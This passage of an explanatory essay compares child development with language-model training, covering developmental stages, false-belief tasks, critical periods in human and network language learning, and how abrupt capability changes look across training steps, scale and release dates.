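# How child development differs from AI training, and what the differences mean for gradual and abrupt change

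## What is compared, and what counts as abrupt change

Child development is the process by which an infant becomes an adult. The body grows, the brain changes, and the child comes to walk, talk, plan and understand other people. AI training is the process by which developers turn a neural network (a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights) into a system that can write, converse or operate software. People who want to predict what AI systems will be able to do next often use child development as a guide, because children reach recognizable milestones at roughly known ages and mostly in a known order. Perhaps AI systems will come to understand other minds, or their own situation (for example, that they are AI models or that somebody is testing them), in similar stages, so that someone who sees one milestone can expect the next.

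Researchers currently make versions of this inference. Mumford (2026), in *AIs and Humans with Agency*, starts from how small children learn to play together and argues that AI agents working beside people will need a *theory of mind*, the understanding that others have thoughts, plans and feelings, which a child has at about 4 or 5. The argument leaves open when, or whether, training would supply it. *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) goes further and assigns released models stages from a scheme of adult development, with GPT-3.5 Turbo at stage 2, GPT-5.4 at stage 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at stage 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating rests on one-word answers, such as "Disappointed" and "Negotiate", and a model might give short answers for reasons unrelated to maturity. According to *The potential* (2025), Wang and colleagues (2024) used the stage theory of the Swiss psychologist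 Jean Piaget to put GPT-4o at about the level of a 20-year-old.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) claims "striking parallels" between how models and children learn language. Part of the evidence comes from studies in which researchers prompted models to write as children of given ages. The language was more complex when the prompt gave an older age, with a sudden increase between ages one and two. But the models had already finished training, so these differences came from changing the prompt, not from development. The review also cites comparisons of copies of a model saved at successive points in training, which are much closer to observing development.

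There is also evidence against the inference. *CogToM* (2026), a set of theory-of-mind tests, arranges tasks in the order in which children master them, from understanding that people like different things to recognizing hidden emotions. A considerable share of the models came near human level on late tasks but failed the earliest ones, which would be very unusual in a child.

### Maturation, learning and stages in children

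*Maturation* is change in a growing organism driven largely by a biological schedule, unlike learning, which depends on particular experiences. An example is the growth of myelin, the insulation that lets signals travel properly along the long fibres between brain areas. Mumford describes it spreading fast in the first five years of life and again in adolescence.

In practice the two are hard to separate. Depth perception, for example, requires both maturation and patterned light in infancy, according to Noba's textbook module *Cognitive Development in Childhood*. If surgeons remove a baby's severe cataracts only later in development, depth perception stays abnormal. Infancy is therefore a *critical period* for depth perception, a span of life (or, in a network, of training) when an experience has effects that it cannot have later.

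Piaget held that thinking moves through four stages: sensorimotor (birth to 2 years), preoperational (2 to 6 or 7), concrete operational (6 or 7 to 11 or 12) and formal operational (from then on). A preoperational child who watches someone pour water into a taller, thinner glass says that there is now more water. The same child says that there is more clay when someone rolls a ball of it into a sausage, and more coins when someone spreads out a row of them. Piaget explained all three mistakes by saying that the child attends to one dimension and ignores the others. This made his stages a strong claim, because a child within a stage should reason alike about problems that look quite different, the stages should come in a fixed order, and the thinking in each should differ in kind from the thinking in the last.

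In Piaget's test of object permanence, infants under about 9 months do not reach for a toy once somebody covers it, and he concluded that they do not understand that hidden objects still exist. Diamond (1985), as Noba reports, varied how long infants had to wait before reaching. Infants retrieved the toy after waits of up to 2 seconds at 6 months and up to 4 seconds at 7 months, and the limit kept rising with age, so what had looked like an abrupt change was gradual. Experience also affects when children come to understand something. The children of potters in Mexican villages know at much younger ages than children without that experience that reshaping clay does not change the amount.

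Fischer and Bullock (1984), in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, concluded that children "do not develop in stages as traditionally defined". Behaviour changes gradually and at different rates in different domains, and children vary in how they develop. They kept a weaker version of the stage idea, in which abilities within one domain tend to appear in an orderly sequence, and many abilities seem to reorganize at about the same time, at around ages 4, 6–7, 10–12 and 14–16 in middle-class Western children. They named a spurt on some continuous measure and a temporary drop in the stability of behaviour across tasks as promising signs of such a reorganization.

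Three decades later, Morris and Thompson (2016) still described the fixed, age-related progression as a myth that has little support but persists, particularly in education. But Flavell, whose work Fischer and Bullock cite repeatedly, thought development might look more stage-like "if only we knew how and where to look".

Part of the dispute was about what "stage" means. Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, distinguished stage as a metaphor, as a description of behaviours that change with age, and as an explanation of why they change. Van der Maas (1992) lists five criteria that Piaget's group required, including an invariant sequence, and notes that they drew considerable criticism. A descriptive sense is enough for comparing children with networks. In this sense, a *stage* is a period of stable performance that differs in kind from the periods before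 and after it.

### The false-belief task

The milestone that comes up most often in comparisons with AI is understanding that someone can hold a false belief. A *false-belief task* tests whether someone predicts that a person in a story will act on a mistaken belief. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic version in 1983, and *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) retells it roughly as follows. Maxi and his mother put chocolate in the blue cupboard, and Maxi leaves for the playground. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to the green cupboard and goes out. Where will Maxi look when he comes home? The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi did not see the move. A child who answers "green" has given the chocolate's real location instead of the place where Maxi thinks it is.

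Wimmer and Perner presented two such sketches. According to their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reprints, none of the 3–4-year-olds were right in both, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds. When 4–6-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the object's first location in only about 20% of cases, so forgetting does not explain most of their errors. When the experimenters added that the character wanted to mislead a rival or inform a friend, children who had identified his belief correctly worked out 85% of the time where he would send that person.

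Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) describe the standard reading of such results as a deep conceptual change, or even a revolution, at around age 4. Wimmer and Perner compared age bands up to three years wide, which is too coarse to show how sudden the change is. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, had better data for this, from 178 studies, and fitted a curve of correct answers against age. Children were wrong more than 80% of the time at 30 months, right half the time at 44 months, and right about 75% of the time at 56 months. Nearly all the tasks offered two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%, and the youngest children were therefore reliably choosing the real location rather than guessing.

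A different test can move the milestone by years. *False-belief understanding in infants* (Baillargeon, Scott and He, 2010) reviews experiments that record infants' spontaneous responses, such as how long they look at a scene, instead of asking them questions. In these experiments, infants in their second year already seem to attribute false beliefs, although, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues note, some researchers hold that only tests in language can show real understanding. Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021) reports a version with three boxes, in which children succeed reliably only at 6 or 7. With two boxes, a child can pass by using a simpler rule, for instance that somebody who did not see the move will pick the wrong box, but that rule doesn't give an answer when there are two wrong boxes.

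Wellman and colleagues found that children did better on some versions of the task, such as when somebody moved the object as a deliberate trick. But these changes helped by about the same amount at every age, and children still went from wrong to right as they got older, so we can't yet conclude that the change at age 4 is an artefact of the test. The result is limited as evidence about infants' looking, because the search for studies ended in January 1998 and the tasks coded were ones in which someone asks the child a question.

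Bloom and German (2000) point out that the task also requires a child to follow two characters through a story and remember both where the chocolate was and where it is now. A child who fails may still know quite a lot about minds. OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, notes that even 3-year-olds are surprisingly good at telling thoughts from physical things.

### How developers make a language model

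*Pretraining* is the first and longest phase of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The weights start at random values. Training software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next word or word-piece with the one that follows, and adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts. Each adjustment is one training step. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called *checkpoints*. A *random seed* is a number that determines the random parts of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. *Scale* is the size of a model, its data or its training computation. Wilcox (2025) attributes much of the practical success of language models to increasing scale.

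After pretraining, developers shape how the model behaves through *post-training*, which is further training on examples, preferences or rewards. According to the second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

A *release* is a model made available outside the developer, on a date the developer chooses. People often run the model inside a *harness*, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. (AI engineers also call this scaffolding, a word that in psychology means the support an adult gives a learning child.) A programmer can improve a harness without changing the model's weights. *Elicitation* is the wider term for getting a trained model to show an ability, whether by prompts, tools, a harness or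 light further training.

Developers of some open models publish their training checkpoints, which makes something like developmental psychology possible. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, argue that researchers can ask the same questions about a model that psychologists ask about a child: whether an ability develops suddenly or gradually, which abilities precede it, and what experience it requires. They tested successive checkpoints on false-belief questions and found that the results depended on model size, amount of training and the wording of the question.

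### Five axes and the width of a transition

A change is abrupt when a lot happens over a small amount of some quantity, so we need to specify which of five candidate quantities we mean.

- *Age* is the time since a child's birth.
- *Training step* is the number of adjustments so far to one network's weights, and checkpoints are the points at which anyone can look.
- *Scale* orders models by size, data or computation.
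- *Release date* is the calendar day on which outsiders get access to a model.
- *Test set-up* covers the questions, the scoring, the prompts, the tools and the harness; Diamond's 2-second wait and Maxi's third box belong here.

A comparison tracks change in a single child or network only when it is made across ages or training steps. Comparisons across scale or release date involve separate models, so a big gap between two neighbouring models is not direct evidence of how either model developed its abilities. When the test set-up varies, the child or model need not change at all. Set-ups also have no natural order unless they differ in some quantity, such as seconds of waiting or number of attempts.

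*Transition width* measures abruptness as the share of a named axis over which performance goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain. It is $w=(x_{90}-x_{10})/L$, where $x_{10}$ and $x_{90}$ are the points at which performance reaches those two levels and $L$ is the length of the axis. A sudden jump has a width near 0, while a linear gain along the whole axis has a width of 0.8.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100,000 steps, and its score on a test rises in a straight line from 0% to 100%. The developer releases the checkpoint from step 5,000, which scores 5%, and a year later releases the checkpoint from step 95,000, which scores 95%. Anyone with access to all the checkpoints sees steady improvement, but everyone else sees no change for a year and then a jump of 90 percentage points.

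Scoring can make the curve steeper even when the axis stays the same. Suppose a test has ten questions and a checkpoint gets credit only if all ten answers are right. If each answer is right independently with probability $p$, the chance of getting credit is $p^{10}$, which reaches 10% only when $p$ is about 0.79 and 90% when $p$ is about 0.99.

| What the observer plots | 10% of the gain | 90% of the gain | Length of axis | Width |
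|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions right, by training step | step 10,000 | step 90,000 | 100,000 steps | 0.80 |
| Score of the newest release, by date | day 365 | day 366 | 730 days | about 0.001 |
| Chance of ten right out of ten, by training step | about step 79,000 | about step 99,000 | 100,000 steps | 0.20 |

The weights have the same history in all three rows. (Wimmer and Perner's rule that a child had to be right in both sketches is a mild case of the all-or-nothing scoring in the last one.)

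The relative width of the children's curve also depends on where the time axis starts and ends. Wellman and colleagues found that the odds of a right answer multiply by 2.94 with each year of age. If that rate holds throughout, the climb from 10% to 90% correct takes $2\ln 9/\ln 2.94$, or about 4.1 years, from roughly 20 to 68 months. The lower end is an extrapolation, since the youngest children in the data were 30 months old. The climb takes up 0.23 of the years from birth to 18, or 0.41 of the first ten years, and hardly looks abrupt on either scale.

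But on the same curve, children are significantly worse than chance up to 41 months and significantly better than chance from 48 months, and seven months is fast. Both descriptions are accurate, but I would put less weight on the seven months because that figure depends partly on the number of studies. More data would narrow the uncertain period in the middle even if no child developed faster. The four-year figure is also limited because it describes groups. If every child switched overnight, but each at a different age, the average would still rise slowly.

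### Whether the comparison is worth making

One position is that training and child learning are too different for children's milestones to be used to predict how a network will develop. *Child Development and Language Model Training* (2025), an article in the philosophy-of-language journal RIFL, explains that people doubt the comparison because training procedures appear to bear little resemblance to human learning and are much less efficient. Children acquire language from 100 million words or fewer, while developers train large models on trillions. Amii's *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* contrasts the jumbles of unrelated text that go into a model with the much smaller input that children get, which is scaled and marked in ways that support learning. It describes the difference between the two trajectories as unsurprising. La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri and colleagues (2025), in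 *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition*, report a difference even for determiners, small words such as "the" and "a".

The other position is that comparison becomes informative once one separates the conditions of learning from innate constraints. *Child Development and Language Model Training* takes this position, and finds similarities in the learner's environment and available language more than in biological or psychological endowment. These conditions are hard to study separately in children, because endowment and experience arrive together and it would be unethical to manipulate a child's exposure to language in order to separate them. With a network, researchers can hold the design fixed and change the amount, order or kind of text. If a pattern familiar from children then appears in a network, which has no genes or body,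 the pattern does not require genes or a body. This shows that experience of language can be enough to produce the pattern, but leaves open whether that is what produces it in children.

The two positions can agree on nearly all the facts, and I think the choice between them depends on what the comparison is for. A forecast of AI milestones from children's milestones needs the two processes to be alike in whatever sets the timing, and there the objections are serious. A test of whether some ingredient is necessary needs them to be unlike, in ways that researchers know about. The differences that bear on timing are these:

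- A child's brain matures while the child learns, whereas a network has no biological schedule.
- Children learn in a body and among people who respond to them, whereas language models learn mostly from text.
- Children and models may acquire the same skills in different orders.
- A network can improve in sudden steps although nothing in it matures.
- Children differ in genes and upbringing, whereas two training runs can differ in their random seed alone.
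- Researchers can put the same false-belief questions to many checkpoints of one model without the model remembering the earlier tests, which they cannot do with a child.
- A parent can watch an infant every day, whereas the public sees most AI models only at release.
- A new prompt or harness can change what a finished model achieves without any further training.

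## Age limits on language learning in people and in language models

Children mature as they learn and networks do not, and language is a good test of how much this difference matters. People who start a language as adults usually end up less fluent than people who start as small children, and researchers can also introduce a language late in a network's training. If the late start harms the network's learning too, maturation may have little to do with why adults end up less fluent.

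### Practice and maturation in one pair of twins

Psychologists tried to separate the effects of maturation and practice long before they could compare children with neural networks. In 1929 Arnold Gesell and Helen Thompson published a study of identical twins, neither of whom could climb stairs at 46 weeks old. According to the encyclopedia entry *Twin Studies*, one twin then practised on stairs every day, with encouragement, while the other had no stairs to climb. After six weeks only the trained twin could climb stairs, but one week later the untrained twin could too.

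The identical twins had the same genes and were the same age, so the main known difference between them was practice on stairs. The trained twin's advantage disappeared within a week. At 53 weeks both twins could climb, one after six weeks of training and the other after none, so age predicted the skill much better than practice did.

One pair of twins is enough to refute the claim that a baby needs weeks of practice on stairs to climb them, but not to establish the usual age for climbing or how much that age varies. The untrained twin still had other relevant experience, since babies strengthen the same muscles by crawling and pulling themselves up. The result therefore separates maturation from practice on stairs, but not from experience as a whole. Gesell found the same pattern in several similar studies, which makes a fluke less likely.

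The results of another famous twin study looked very different. Myrtle McGraw, a psychologist at Columbia University, trained a boy called Johnny almost from birth and left his twin Jimmy to grow up without special exercises. Time magazine reported that at 19 months Johnny was swimming, diving, climbing, jumping and roller-skating far beyond Jimmy's ability. According to *Experimental Twins*, McGraw wanted to find the age at which practice starts to improve performance. The two studies are compatible because Gesell and Thompson's result is about whether a twin could climb stairs at all, which nearly every child eventually does, whereas few toddlers would ever roller-skate without training.

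### When grammar learning declines in people

Wilder Penfield and Lamar Roberts brought the idea of a critical period into the study of language in 1959. In 1967, Eric Lenneberg argued that people need to acquire language between age two and puberty. Vanhove (2013) points out in *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* that Lenneberg relied mostly on first-language cases, such as deaf children and children with serious cognitive impairments, and did not deny that adults can learn foreign languages.

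Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, explain why comparing how well people finally speak a language with the age at which they started doesn't reveal the age limit. Suppose that learning ability collapses at 15 and that mastering a language takes ten years. Someone who starts at 5 has ten years before the collapse, someone who starts at 6 has nine, and so on. Final proficiency would then fall with every starting age after 5, even though nobody's ability to learn had changed before 15.

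To estimate learning ability itself, they needed people who differed in current age, starting age and years of experience, and they needed a great many of them. They put a ten-minute English grammar quiz online that guessed each person's native language and dialect, and people shared it more than 300,000 times on Facebook. The analysis covered 669,498 people and 95 test questions. The model behind it treats a person's grammar $g$ at age $t$ as

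$$g(t)=1-\exp\left(-\int_{t_e}^{t}E\,r(s)\,ds\right)$$

where $t_e$ is the age of first exposure, $E$ adjusts for how much English that kind of learner gets, and $r$ is how fast the person learns at each age. Grammar improves quickly at first and then levels off. The speed $r$ stays constant up to some age and then falls along an S-shaped curve, which can be steep or shallow.

In the best-fitting model, learning speed starts to decline at 17.4 years. This model accounted for 89% of the variation in held-out data, compared with 66% for a model in which learning speed never changes and 70% for one in which it drops once and then stays level. Yet people who learned English by living among its speakers had to start by about 10 to 12 to become as good at it as people who were bilingual from birth. The two ages are consistent because grammar takes so long to learn. Even native speakers kept improving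 until about 30, and someone who starts at 14 has only a few years of fast learning before the decline.

A decline in learning ability at age 17.4 fits poorly with several biological explanations. It comes too late to be explained by the loss of brain connections in early childhood or by the hormones of puberty, and girls, who reach puberty earlier than boys, did not decline earlier. Hartshorne and colleagues leave open whether the cause is biological, social or environmental. In many countries, people leave school at about this age.

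Two later papers examined how sharp the drop is. Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, acknowledge that the 2018 model was biased towards sharp drops. They added participants, for a total of 1,131,401, and wrote a model that could also fit smooth declines. They defined the critical age as the point where learning speed has fallen to 95% of its original level. Four combinations of model and scoring method gave estimates between 17.87 and 18.34 years, and the widest confidence interval ran from about 17 to 19.3.

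In *Critical Period Claim Revisited* (2022), van der Slik and colleagues raised a different objection, that the original analysis had fitted a single decline to all learners. They reanalysed the 2018 data separately for each type of learner. For monolinguals, people bilingual from birth and early immersion learners, a continuous decline fitted better than a sudden break. Only two groups showed a break: people who learned English outside English-speaking countries, at 18.6 years, and late immersion learners, at 19.0. Van der Slik and colleagues attributed these breaks to schooling rather than to changes in the learner's mind. Chen and Hartshorne's more flexible curve doesn't answer this objection, because pooling several kinds of learner can still hide differences among them. *No critical period for learning grammar* (University of Groningen, 2016) reports brainwave recordings from second-language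 learners that also show a gradual decline.

The evidence for some decline with age is strong, but the evidence that the decline is abrupt is weaker, at least for people who grow up with English. The researchers also discarded repeat attempts, so all of these quiz analyses compare different people, and none shows an individual's learning ability falling at 17.

### Delaying English in a language model

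People who start a second language late also tend to have a well-practised first language, less free time and a different social life, so it is hard to tell from human data alone whether the decline comes from maturation or from experience. Language models allow a cleaner test. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained models on two languages and varied when the second one began.

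They were testing the view that learning itself uses up *plasticity*, the capacity to change in response to experience. There is a plausible mechanism for this. In a network with random weights, the units tend to take middling values, and errors cause large changes in the weights. During training, the units move towards extreme values, which makes them harder to shift even when the network's predictions are bad. If this happens to every successful learner, a network should have a critical period too, without any biological schedule.

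People show two effects that the experiment could look for. One is that a second language becomes harder to learn with age. The other concerns forgetting: adults who emigrate rarely lose their first language entirely, but children can. Korean-born adoptees in France did not recognize Korean, even though some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years. (The researchers left out late exposure to a first language, as happens to some deaf people who get late access to sign language.)

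They used two small models, GPT-2 with 137 million weights and RoBERTa with 125 million. GPT-2 predicts the next piece of text, and RoBERTa fills in missing pieces. Each language supplied 600 million tokens (words or word-pieces) from film subtitles, books and Wikipedia, and training normally went through each language's text six times. One such pass is an *epoch*. The researchers measured English in three ways:

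- *Perplexity* measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better.
- BLiMP, a grammar test, pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model is right if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.
- GLUE, a set of comprehension tasks, comes with some further training on each task.

One experiment tested how well models learn a language introduced late, by training them on English after German or Finnish. Another trained them on English first and tested how much of it they retained.

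| Training order | Human counterpart | Final English when German or Finnish comes first | English when it comes first, at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | Monolingual | Best result | Still improving |
| Both languages mixed from the start | Bilingual from birth | Slightly worse than one after the other | About as good as the other language |
| One language, then the other | Emigrant who stops using the first language | Worse than English only | Almost entirely lost |
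| One language, then both mixed | Emigrant who keeps using the first language | Worse than a complete switch in GPT-2, better in RoBERTa | Kept |
| One language, then the other with a penalty on weight change | Late learner with reduced plasticity | Much worse | Partly kept |

Ordinary training gave the opposite of the human pattern on both counts. Models that began training on English late ended up as good at it as models trained on it from the start, or slightly better. Models also quickly lost their English once training on it stopped.

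A critical period like the human one might appear only after longer training, so the researchers also trained models for 48 epochs on each language. Starting English that late still did no visible harm, and the models still got worse at their first language after the switch, despite eight times as much training on it. The researchers then tried ten other natural languages and the programming language Java before English, with 100 million tokens each. More distantly related languages left English perplexity slightly worse, but grammar scores varied almost at random. Starting with Java helped English grammar more than starting with most of the natural languages.

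The comparison between late and early English is partly confounded, because a model that switches completely to English can lose its German, whereas a model with mixed training has to retain both languages. Constantinescu and colleagues also treat the gap between monolingual and mixed training as another departure from the human pattern, on the grounds that people who are bilingual from birth resemble monolinguals. Hartshorne and colleagues, however, found a small gap between these two groups in a much larger sample.

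### Adding a critical period by hand

The last row of the table is an attempt to build the missing human effects into a network. When English began, the researchers added a penalty for changing weights that had been important for the first language. The method is called *elastic weight consolidation*, and training then reduces

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{2}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta),\qquad R(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

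Here $\mathcal{L}_2$ is the loss on the second language, $\theta_i$ is one weight, and $\theta_i^{*}$ is that weight's value at the end of first-language training. $F_i$ is the weight's *Fisher information*, which estimates how much the model's predictions depend on it, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The formula for $R$ is the method's usual form. The model can change as freely as before when $\lambda=0$, but with a very large $\lambda$ it keeps the first language and learns almost nothing of the second.

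The researchers chose $\lambda$ so that each model ended up about equally good at both languages, using 20 for GPT-2 and 150 for RoBERTa. The models then showed both human effects at once, learning the late language less well and partly retaining the early one. More training did not overcome the penalty, because performance in the second language levelled off early.

The method partly guarantees this outcome, because a penalty for moving the weights away from their first-language values will almost inevitably protect the first language and obstruct the second. The result does show that a single loss of plasticity is enough to produce both effects, so a theory of human critical periods doesn't need a separate cause for each. But it isn't evidence that the brain does anything similar. The researchers also switched on the penalty all at once, so plasticity dropped abruptly over training steps,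 whereas the human decline may extend over years.

The experiment refutes the claim that every successful learner must develop a critical period. Constantinescu and colleagues say their results give only weak support to the claim that people need an innate mechanism for one, since other learners, possibly including people, might still lose plasticity through experience. It is also debatable whether these models were successful learners. In the runs with two languages, GPT-2 chose the grammatical sentence about 75% of the time, compared with 89% agreement for people and 50% for guessing.

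### Early blur in image networks

In vision, however, artificial neural networks show a critical period. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, gave image-recognition networks blurred pictures early in training and sharp ones later. The early blur left lasting damage, much as a baby's depth perception stays abnormal when surgeons remove cataracts late. Even a simple network trained to recognize handwritten digits showed the effect.

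The damage was much milder when the early images were pure white noise, even though noise contains no information about the world and blurred pictures contain some. Achille and colleagues explain that a network trained on blurred pictures wrongly learns that images have no fine detail. The damaged networks had more Fisher information in their weights than normal ones, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the networks had to memorize the right answers case by case. Fisher information also tracked how sensitive a network was to blur at different points in training.

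These results are compatible with those from language models. The results from image networks show that early experience can have lasting effects without biological maturation, and those from language models show that learning doesn't always produce a critical period. Whether training produces one may depend on what the network learns first and how training continues.

The contrast between blur and noise suggests that a late start may do much less harm than a misleading one. A model that begins with German starts English late, but it learns nothing false about English that later training can't correct, and much of what it learns may be useful, whereas a network that begins with blurred pictures learns the wrong lesson about the images it will be tested on. This is only a partial explanation, because the two sets of experiments also differ in architecture, task and training settings. A more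 direct test would be to train a language model on corrupted English first and see whether correct English could repair the damage.

### The learning-rate schedule as an artificial timetable

One of those training settings, the *learning rate*, resembles a maturational schedule. It controls how far each training step moves the network's weights. Developers usually lower it as training goes on, because large changes late in training can undo what the network has already learned. This makes the network less plastic over time, on a timetable chosen in advance.

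Constantinescu and colleagues lowered the learning rate during every run, but when the second language came after the first, they raised it again at the switch. Developers usually do this when they train a finished model on something new. The researchers acknowledge that raising the rate may have made the models artificially plastic, which could help explain why no critical period appeared. It is as if adults regained some of a child's ability to learn when they enrolled in a language course. So the result applies to training in which the rate is raised at the switch, and a model kept at the low rate might have had more trouble with English.

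A learning-rate schedule from research on image networks illustrates the size of the effect. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes networks with two input pathways, one of which received a picture shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged again to imitate a cataract. The learning rate started at 0.075 and fell by 3% every epoch, so it halved about every 23 epochs and would be about 5% of its starting value after 100. In plain gradient training, where each step is the learning rate times the gradient, the same gradient would then move the weights only about a twentieth as far. With a decline of 1% per epoch, halving would take about 69 epochs. The developer could also restart the schedule, which would return the rate to 0.075.

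Other settings matter too. Achille and colleagues found that stronger *weight decay*, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, made the critical period for blur longer and less sharp. How abrupt a network's critical period looks over training steps can therefore depend on the strength of weight decay chosen for training.

The order of the data affects timing even more plainly. In the language experiments, the researchers chose to start English at the first step, after six epochs of German, or after 48. The training step at which a model learns English grammar would therefore differ greatly across the three schedules, and none of the three results would describe language models in general.

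A child's age is only a rough guide to when the child will learn something, but it is more informative than a model's count of training steps. Gesell and Thompson's twins climbed stairs within about a week of each other despite very different amounts of practice, and two analyses with different models and samples put the start of the decline in grammar learning between ages 17 and 19. Some of this regularity may come from institutions such as schools rather than from the brain, but it is still useful for prediction. A count of training steps is comparably useful only when a new model is trained in nearly the same way as an earlier one, including the data, their order and the learning-rate schedule. A network left untrained for a week would have exactly the same weights at the end of it, whereas Gesell and Thompson's untrained twin learned to climb stairs.

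## What children learn from people and bodies, and models from text

During the extra week in which Gesell and Thompson's untrained twin became able to climb stairs, the baby was also crawling around among people. A language model in pretraining has only text, with no surroundings to explore and nobody to respond to. If children depend on people or movement for some of what they learn, a model may learn the same things in a different order, or in a way that children's ages don't help predict. Researchers have tested this by taking away a live speaker, a shared language or a body, and checking what the learner can still do.

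### Mandarin from a person and from a recording

Young infants can tell apart the speech sounds of any language, but between 6 and 12 months they become much worse at distinguishing foreign ones. *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether a few hours of Mandarin could reverse this decline in American infants, and whether the speaker had to be in the room.

The researchers first randomly assigned 32 infants from English-speaking homes, aged about 9 months, to sessions in Mandarin or English. Each infant came to 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks. Native speakers read from picture books and played with toys, making eye contact and using the infants' names. The researchers then tested whether the infants could tell apart two Mandarin consonants that English lacks. One consonant played repeatedly, then changed to the other. If an infant turned toward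 a mechanical toy when the sound changed, the toy moved.

Another 32 infants of the same age heard Mandarin on DVDs, half with picture and sound and half with sound alone. The speakers and materials were the same as in the live sessions.

| Exposure | Infants who finished | Average Mandarin syllables heard | Attention (1 to 5) | Mandarin test (50% is guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live Mandarin | 10 | 33,120 | 3.53 | 65.7% |
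| Live English | 11 | None | 3.59 | 56.7% |
| Mandarin video | 15 | 49,866 | 2.79 | No better than live English |
| Mandarin sound only | 13 | 49,866 | 1.48 | No better than live English |

After about five hours with live speakers, the American infants did about as well as infants in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives. The infants who heard recordings learned nothing measurable, although they heard more Mandarin. They heard the two contrasting syllables used in the test about 60% more often, roughly 3,490 times compared with 2,150 for the live group. Those syllables made up 7.0% of the recorded speech and 6.5% of the live speech.

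It isn't clear how the live speaker helped. Infants were less attentive to recordings, which could be the whole explanation. The video group was much more attentive than the sound-only group but learned no more, which is some evidence against this, though perhaps learning needs more attention than either group gave. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that infants also use social cues. For example, an infant who follows the speaker's gaze to a toy may find it easier to pick out the toy's name from the speech.

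The design also has a weakness. The researchers randomized infants within each experiment, but the comparison between live and recorded speech is between infants in different experiments, and 11 of the 32 infants dropped out of the first experiment compared with 4 of the 32 in the second. Infants can also learn some things from recordings. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites experiments in which infants regained sensitivity to faces of another race from daily videos, and to foreign musical rhythms from a CD.

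Kuhl and colleagues explain the original decline by "neural commitment", meaning that learning the sounds of one language interferes with hearing those of another. Constantinescu and colleagues tested a similar idea in language models, that learning itself uses up plasticity. But five hours of live Mandarin reversed the decline for this contrast, so the commitment is still quite weak at 9 months.

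### Adults with few signs for thoughts

A more drastic test comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children began to create a new sign language in the 1970s. The first children's version was simple, and younger children who arrived later made it more complex. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) compared eight signers from the first cohort with ten from the second in 2001, and followed up two years later.

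They used a false-belief task that requires very little language. In the version Scientific American describes, the participant sees a picture story like Maxi's, about two boys and a toy, and completes it by choosing the picture that shows where the returning boy will look for the toy.

Signers from the first cohort were adults by then, but they produced few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and they failed the task. The second cohort did much better. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Social Mind*, some of the first cohort had improved at the task two years later, and their language had improved too. *Language promotes false-belief understanding* concludes that language learning drives the development of a mature theory of mind "over and above social experience".

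Pyers and Senghas studied few people and did not assign them to cohorts. The improvement within the same adults is better evidence than the difference between cohorts, because lasting differences between people can't explain it. But adults whose language improves probably also have more conversations about other people, and the researchers could not vary the two separately. Their measurements were two years apart, so they also can't show whether any individual changed suddenly or gradually.

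Other research on deaf people mostly supports a role for language:

- Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied deaf adults who had grown up with gestures of their own (homesigners) instead of a shared sign language. Watching people interact had not been enough for them to develop the ability. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, add that homesigners with at least 25 years of life experience could still work out what another person sees.
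- Morgan and Kegl, in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, tested 22 deaf Nicaraguans aged 7 to 39, and found that access to sign language by age 10 strongly predicted success. The adults who improved in Pyers and Senghas' study make a strict cut-off at 10 unlikely.
- *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* points out that language predicts deaf children's success even on tasks with hardly any words. This suggests that children need language to develop the reasoning, and not only to follow the question.
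- On the other side, *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study of deaf young adults in which neither sign language ability nor the age of learning to sign predicted performance. But its tasks were more advanced ones, such as understanding a double bluff, and the test format probably relied on written language.

In *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, Tager-Flusberg (2011) argues that the task doesn't measure the whole ability, so the first cohort may have had some understanding of other people even though they failed it.

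The Nicaraguan adults had social experience but not much language, and their failure on false-belief tasks is evidence that social experience alone is not enough. Everyone in the study had social experience, so we can't tell from it whether language alone is enough. That leaves open whether a language model, which has no social experience, can learn what it needs from an enormous amount of text about what people think and want. The results do undermine the use of age as a guide. Most children pass false-belief tasks at 4 or 5, but these adults were still failing them decades after that age, and some then improved when their language did.

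### One child's recordings

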